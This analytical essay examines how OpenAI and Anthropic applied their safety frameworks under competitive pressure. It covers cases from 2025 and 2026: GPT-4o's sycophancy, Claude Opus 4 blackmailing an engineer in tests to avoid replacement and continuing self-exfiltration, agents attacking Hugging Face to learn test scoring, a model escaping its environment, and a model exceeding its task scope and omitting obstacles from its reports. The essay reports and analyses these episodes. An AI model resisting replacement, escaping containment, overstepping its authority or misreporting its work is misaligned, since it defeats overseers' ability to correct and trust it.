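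## Safety commitments and release decisions under competition

By 2025, several AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for what they would do if their models became dangerous. Each framework links levels of capability to the safeguards the company promises to have in place before it goes further. A company that makes these decisions early, with no launch waiting, should find it easier to hold back later. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months.

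If Carlsmith was right about deployment pressure, we should expect companies to make exceptions to their safety commitments based on what their competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

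If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information that supports this claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

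OpenAI's justification is that a careless release by a rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This reasoning makes sense for misuse. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, while an equally capable rival's stop only 50. The people OpenAI turns away can try the rival, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent less harm than they seem to.

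The argument is much weaker for a system that seeks power on its own. A criminal can use one company's model in place of another's, but if OpenAI and a rival each release a misaligned system, there are two such systems in the world. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate dangers elsewhere in the framework, but the exception applies to both.

OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards a great deal and still keep its promise to stay above the rival. In the example, its safeguards could go from stopping 95 out of 100 attempts to stopping 51, so nearly ten times as many would succeed. The condition on overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI applies that condition itself, and small increases in risk may not look meaningful. Suppose one reckless release creates a 2% chance of disaster, and ten other developers each add 0.3 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards.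 Each can call its own contribution minor, but together they add 3 points, more than the original release.

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it formally adjusts its requirements.

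Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and quoted a short version of it, in which OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI listed the conditions immediately after that sentence, which on its own sounds like permission to follow a reckless rival. The Decoder noted that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, the pressure was already leading OpenAI to cut testing time, which a company can do without changing its official requirements.

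### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. The previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, committed the company to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it couldn't show it had the required safeguards. It could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

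A footnote already contained an exception to this promise. Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since Anthropic itself would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

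Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and calls the reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The situation closely resembles Carlsmith's feedback loop, in which each company has to accept more risk or drop out.

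The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. The first three rows of the table below summarise Anthropic's commitments, and the last row shows a case those commitments don't cover.

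| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does. |
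| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay. |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence about competitors is unclear. | No specific promise to delay. |

The last row includes the situation that most worried Carlsmith, in which a careful company faces a close and careless rival. That row is also where a promise to pause would hurt the company most.

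The two companies' commitments also differ when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements still apply, because it keeps them unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay may not apply, because it depends on having good evidence that Anthropic is well ahead or that its competitors are being careful. Anthropic expects to lack this information in many cases, and says it will have to use its best judgement.

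Anthropic must still explain its decision if it goes ahead. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must both approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. These rules make a risky decision harder to hide, and the board or the trust could refuse to approve it, but no rule requires them to.

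### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When Anthropic announced the new version, it gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Evidence can therefore arrive too late to affect the model it describes, which is a practical problem for anyone who hopes that warnings will bring restraint. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

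The second reason was that governments had not responded as Anthropic had hoped they would when models reached dangerous levels of capability. In its view, the US federal government had put competitiveness and growth first. The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". According to the news site Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider more bluntly that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

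Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause depends on competition, though the company describes several other problems too. Uncertain tests and impossible security requirements aren't enough to justify dropping the pledge, because it was meant for cases in which safeguards weren't ready. If they couldn't be made ready, the old policy required Anthropic to stop. The company must therefore also claim that stopping while its competitors continued would make the world less safe.

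*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, summarises the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Critics can reasonably object that if Anthropic had only meant to pause when its rivals did, it could have said so in 2023. Employees, customers and governments may have trusted the company more because the promise seemed unconditional. The footnote in the previous version weakens this objection but doesn't answer it. Anthropic would have paused under the old policy unless a rival's behaviour gave it a reason not to, whereas it now makes a specific promise to delay only if its rivals' position or behaviour makes a delay safe enough.

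### The case for conditional promises

Both companies' exceptions can be read more favourably. If a company promises to stop whatever happens, and then breaks the promise when a rival catches up, it misleads everyone who relied on it. Stating the conditions beforehand gives governments a more accurate idea of what voluntary restraint can achieve and where they need to step in. Anthropic says it could have made its future requirements easy to meet, and so kept its pledge in name, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

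Conditional promises can also be better at influencing rivals. Suppose that in the game described earlier, one company promises to be careful whatever its rival does. The rival then gets 3 points for being careful and 4 for cutting corners, so it cuts corners. But if the first company promises to be careful only when its rival is, the rival gets 1 point for cutting corners and still gets 3 for being careful, so it does better by being careful.

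However, this works only if the rival believes the promise and each company can check what the other is doing. It also gets harder as the number of companies grows. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all relevant competitors are careful. If there were five, and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five would be is about 33%.

The favourable reading also accepts much of what Carlsmith predicted. He claimed only that competition would put developers at a disadvantage for being cautious, not that they would give in to it dishonestly or happily. A company that honestly explains why it can't promise to stop alone is describing that pressure. The remaining dispute is whether the company should give in, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing that the world is safer if it stays at the frontier. That interest doesn't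 make the belief false, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to judge it. A change in a promise also doesn't show what a company will do in an emergency. The pauses that began in July 2026 are better evidence of that.

### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model after receiving a warning about its behaviour. Neither warning concerned one of the main capabilities the companies' frameworks restricted, such as helping people make biological weapons, so the decisions depended more on ordinary judgement than on formal promises.

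On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, before the release, its automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

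OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' feedback, but released it because users had responded positively. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call", it wrote. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The likely causes of the problem help explain why the tests missed it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. But OpenAI also uses such ratings to compare a new version with the old one in user trials. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, even if it does so by telling people what they want to hear. The programmer Simon Willison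 (2025) wrote in a blog post that he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was using automated tests and user trials to overrule its testers, whose hands-on sessions he and OpenAI call "vibe checks".

The update was superficially attractive in almost exactly Carlsmith's sense, because the flaw was part of what made it look good. It was also arguably misaligned, since the behaviour was unintended and seems to have come from what OpenAI trained the model to pursue. But it wasn't power-seeking, because flattering a user doesn't give the model more money or computing power, or protect it from being switched off, and OpenAI replaced it without resistance.

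OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its account. A company might prefer to leave them out, and rivalry may have made OpenAI more eager to please users, but misjudgement is enough to explain the decision. In terms of the decision model, OpenAI underestimated the chance of bad behaviour because it trusted a poor measurement, like the firm in the earlier example that overestimated its tests.

The quick reversal is some evidence for the corrective feedback that Carlsmith hoped for. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. But this case was easy because users could see the flattery and the old model was ready to use. OpenAI would get no such complaints in advance about a system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to seize power.

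### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic received a much more explicit warning. It had hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked, and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the model deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

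Anthropic had also seen similar behaviour. It thought the main cause was that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some of the scenarios were obviously artificial. Anthropic then changed the training, including by restoring a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out, and believed these changes had largely fixed the obedience problem.

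The model that Anthropic released in May 2025 was therefore different from the one Apollo had warned about, but Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like other models already in use. Apollo had objected to a measured rate of deception, so the most direct response would have been to measure that rate again.

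Some worrying behaviour also remained. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 84% of trials, even when the emails implied that its replacement would be more capable and share its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and found that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it could use them. In another scenario, once the model believed it had started to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, it generally continued. Anthropic tried to correct this tendency only very late in training, and the released version still largely had it.

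These are much better examples than GPT-4o of what Carlsmith meant by power-seeking, because the model was trying to avoid replacement or escape control. They also fit his expectation that early deception would be crude. When Anthropic told the model to do something harmful in secret while completing an ordinary task, the model consistently failed to hide what it was doing. But the behaviour occurred in invented, sometimes extreme situations, and Anthropic found no evidence of hidden goals that persisted across situations. The results show what the model could do under pressure, but not how often it would face that pressure in use.

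The model was attractive because it was useful, especially for programming. Anthropic knew about its problems and published them, so it hadn't been fooled by good behaviour in testing. It released the model because it thought the dangerous behaviour was rare, easy to notice and beyond the model's ability to carry out, and because it trusted its own security to prevent an escape. Carlsmith's decision model allows for developers knowingly releasing a system with such problems. The decision may well have been reasonable for a model this weak, but the same reasoning becomes more dangerous as models get more capable, because it depends on what the model can't do.

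Anthropic was also cautious about the risk that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people make biological or similar weapons. It hadn't established that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it accepted the extra costs of releasing the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required for that level of capability. It also gave the public a chance to judge the warning, unlike Boeing, which withheld its alarming simulator result from the regulator. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) soon reported both the blackmail and Apollo's advice.

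Competition was part of the background. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's two new models beat OpenAI's latest on a software engineering test, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behind them. Delaying the release would have postponed that advantage, and a company in a hurry might well skip a second round of outside testing. But Anthropic's stated reasons for the release were about the model's behaviour and abilities, and there is no direct evidence that fear of a rival drove the decision. Fortune also noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised for late or missing safety reports. If a company that publishes a frank report gets headlines about blackmail while a silent competitor avoids them, competition may discourage companies from disclosing safety findings as well as from delaying releases.

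## What developers did after the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI easily reversed the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail only in a fictional scenario. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic then reported more incidents, and both stopped some of their work. These responses are better evidence about developers' restraint than a written policy is, because both companies were trying to finish models and were worried about rivals when they responded.

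| Warning | Response | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July. | OpenAI pauses some training and holds back its largest planned run. | Two weeks for the training. The largest run restarts on 28 August. | Another OpenAI model gets out of its test environment in September. |
| Anthropic discloses on 30 July that its models broke into three organisations during tests. | Anthropic halts external hacking tests and pauses its riskier training environments. | Several weeks. | Anthropic releases a new model on 1 September and discloses a fourth incident that month. |
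| OpenAI says on 7 August that its Astra model may have "Critical" hacking ability. | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls. | 27 days from the warning to the release. | GPT-6 Astra comes out from 3 September, with its strongest cyber functions restricted. |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access in September. | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models. | 11 days. | Training resumes on 1 October, with internet access blocked. |
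| GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks. | OpenAI shelves it in late September. | About seven weeks until a successor. | GPT-6.1 Sol comes out on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an independent investigation the same month. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

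OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes this as a two-week pause affecting its latest models intended for deployment.

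Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That was 39 days after OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely attackers. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

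OpenAI used the time to better isolate its test environments and extend monitoring. Before the attack, it had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It also moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, to delay it least.

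In retrospective tests, OpenAI found that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. The agents had more freedom in the company's own research than a paying customer would have given them, partly because testing what a model can do often requires switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. The difference also fits Carlsmith's account of incentives, because customers and regulators see a product's failures more readily than an experiment's.

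### GPT-6 Astra

Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has this level of ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

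No law required the delay, and a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause.

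Three days after the warning, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra but said it would eventually release it. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and on 3 September it released what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was extra delay, because the timing of the release had been unclear before August.

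OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse more requests from everyone else. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

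The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong. Like the system in Carlsmith's report that testers penalise for lying, Astra may have learned to avoid only this particular misbehaviour. Zero attempts in a test modelled on July's attack is weaker evidence that Astra wouldn't attempt a new kind of attack.

### The September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The pause also followed news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while gathering data from US government websites, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* ("OpenAI has resumed training its most powerful AI models, disconnecting them from the internet").

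OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company disclosed this three weeks later, on 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they used. It said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder one may exist. This testing, done before training resumed, is a good example of the correction Carlsmith hoped for. But the security work of July and August hadn't fixed these weaknesses, and the September incident came 23 days after the largest run restarted.

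In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

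### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also shelved a nearly finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported on 29 September that the company wouldn't release it because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI also said the model wasn't good enough at telling users what work it had done. This is the clearest case of restraint in 2026, because OpenAI had a more advanced model to sell and chose not to release it.

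OpenAI still released other models during the pause in training: its list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. A pause in training doesn't stop a company from selling models it has already trained, so customers may hardly have noticed the pause.

In terms of Carlsmith's decision model, OpenAI's best alternative to deploying GPT-6.1 Astra was very good, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and launch a cheaper model that nearly matched it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned $500 million before a successor was ready, but that without it customers would spend $400 million of that on OpenAI's other models. Shelving it would cost OpenAI $100 million, while a company whose only product was the unsafe model would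 lose the whole $500 million.

It also matters whether the cheaper models shared the fault. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained both models with methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Sol was related to the shelved model in the same way, it might have had some of the same problems, although they could do less harm in a weaker model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for customers' hardest projects. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar fault was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Because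 OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still be much better than the shelved one. Even so, OpenAI released a model that was worse in this respect than the one its customers already had.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough. Seven weeks after the earlier model, OpenAI was selling a more capable system with roughly the same alignment scores as in September.

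The limits on hacking ability changed quickly as well. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and ways to exploit them. Twelve days later it put GPT-6.2 on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that this gave everyone capabilities that OpenAI had just called too risky for general release. That is an overstatement if OpenAI trained the public version of GPT-6.2 to refuse most dangerous requests, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. But the model would still have the ability, so the protection would depend on users being unable to get around the refusals.

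There was a good reason to release these tools, because each month of delay would leave people exposed to flaws that the tools could have found. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity, and that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Carlsmith's engineered chimpanzees create the same pressure when they offer to design a vaccine.

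### Anthropic's partial pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, according to the Anadolu Agency (July 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

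Anthropic also kept releasing products. 9to5Mac reported that Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, the day after the post. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

Anthropic responded much as OpenAI had. It stopped the work most like what had gone wrong and let most of its business continue. This may be the right response to a specific fault. It is less suitable if the incidents come from how developers generally train their models, because the products they keep selling may then have the same underlying problem.

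### Whether these were warning shots

An incident in a test can count as a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense if people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking by a strategically aware but comparatively weak system.

The attack on Hugging Face meets most of this definition. OpenAI hadn't intended its agents to attack the company, and people eventually stopped them. The agents gained access to someone else's computers because it was useful for another goal. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, as when the hide-and-seek agents locked up the ramps. But learning how a test is scored is a narrow aim compared with making money or avoiding shutdown. It is also hard to know whether the agents were strategically aware, because they could exchange thousands of messages about a task without understanding what they would gain from lasting power.

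The September escape fits Carlsmith's example of a system breaking out of containment well, although a model can use an open connection without any larger plan. In Anthropic's incidents, the error was mostly human if a faulty setup led a model to treat a real company as part of the exercise. If the model had good evidence that the company was real and carried on anyway, its objectives are a more likely cause.

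GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest candidate for power-seeking. A coding agent that rewrites files nobody asked it to touch has exceeded its scope, but it hasn't necessarily gained any power. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence that a developer will hold back an unreliable system, but only indirect evidence that it would hold back a power-seeking one.

So at least two of these events were warning shots or close to it, and they were far milder than the disaster in the narrow-band argument. There may have been many more. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour in July. Many of these incidents may have been trivial, but their number is evidence against the worry that systems would learn to hide their misbehaviour before people had seen much of it.

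In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were probably behind it, and by then the victim had already made the attack public. The agents did limited damage in that time, but a more capable system might do much more.

The incidents also fall largely outside Carlsmith's six premises. They are closer to what he calls unintentional deployment, and he would add only a percentage point or two to his total for all the cases his premises omit. In July, nobody had decided to release the agents, so a company that refused to launch an unsafe product would still have had this accident. But pressure can contribute before release, because a company in a hurry has less time to secure its test environments, as Critch and Krueger warned. Carlsmith's allowance looks low on this evidence, but small break-ins are much more common than catastrophes, and we can't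 infer the rate of catastrophes from the rate of break-ins.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a total. Experts who spoke to Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company that was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

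The lasting cost of monitoring is probably higher than the cost of the investigation. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year on work that needed monitoring would spend another $200 million a year to monitor it, more than 13 times the highest estimate for the investigation. The monitoring is an alignment tax in Carlsmith's sense, and OpenAI agreed to pay it without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

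OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. A competitor with looser safeguards could offer customers fewer delays and interruptions.

OpenAI lost little time. If AI ability could be measured with one number that doubled every four months, a company that made no progress for 11 days would fall behind by a factor of about 1.06. Stopping for 39 days, the longest that OpenAI can have held back its largest run because of the attack, would put it behind by a factor of 1.25. Both figures overstate the loss, since most of OpenAI's work continued and some of its engineering would have been necessary anyway.

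We therefore know that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks, the permanent burden of monitoring, and the loss of one model it could nearly replace. Carlsmith's argument concerns harder cases, such as one where making a system safe would take two years and a rival would overtake the company in three months. The pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to what OpenAI would do in that case.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

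A company that pauses alone takes all the losses from the pause, so the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for broader measures. Forkast reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 28 July that the company might need to pace the development of AI. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

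The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to regardless of what other companies did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). Conditional promises to be careful only work if each company can check on the others. Evaluators could make that possible, though they don't slow anyone down by themselves. METR and Redwood found hidden weaknesses at OpenAI, which suggests that evaluators can discover things a company has missed.

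According to ETV Bharat (September 2026), Meta head Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the idea that companies can be trusted to hold back by themselves, but it doesn't address Carlsmith's worry about the number of developers, since a delay at Meta doesn't protect anyone from a company that makes a different choice.

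President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in September 2026. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). Unlike the nuclear industry's inspection scheme that Askell and colleagues discuss, it is not backed by a regulator.

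The United States and China cooperated a little more than Carlsmith's pessimism about international coordination might suggest. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either side to delay a model, which Aschenbrenner's moratorium or Soares's worldwide coordination would require.

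### Whether rivals shaped the response

OpenAI didn't mention competitors when it explained its pauses in August, and it didn't invoke its framework's exception for careless rivals. It paused before it discussed coordination. This counts against the strongest version of the argument from competition, in which no company can stop until the others do.

Timing may have made the pauses easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents in the summer, and their partial pauses probably overlapped in August, so neither had to slow down while its main rival trained at full speed. A company might behave differently if it alone had suffered an embarrassing accident and its rival was about to take the lead.

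Competition is easier to see in how the pauses ended. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to go public, and advertised that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The timing could be a coincidence, but it gives a sense of the sales and attention OpenAI might have lost by waiting another month.

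Altman's answer to Amodei is the most direct evidence that one company's conduct affected another's, and in that case it led to more caution. A rival's behaviour can therefore make a company either more or less cautious. But outside evaluators are much easier to promise than a slower release schedule, and neither man committed his company to slowing its releases unless the other company did the same.

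### The best case for each side

On an optimistic reading, restraint worked much as Garfinkel had hoped. Visible failures came while the systems were weak enough to contain. OpenAI stopped training twice without a law requiring it, kept its largest run on hold until it had met new requirements, and gave up a flagship model because the model exceeded its instructions. It acted on the warning about Astra even though it could say only that it couldn't rule out the danger. The September pause is especially hard for a pessimist to explain, since OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because of an escape that it had contained in its own laboratory. Carlsmith had reason to fear that outsiders would dismiss such an event as artificial, but OpenAI took it seriously.

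Someone who thinks deployment pressure won can accept all of this and point to what happened next. Each pause ended within weeks, and new products came out during the September pause. Twenty-seven days after OpenAI raised the alarm about the most dangerous capability it had ever measured in a model, that capability was on sale, with safeguards. The replacement for the shelved model had about the same alignment scores as its predecessor and a worse record of reporting obstacles. The proposals that would have slowed every developer led to a voluntary accord and more talks.

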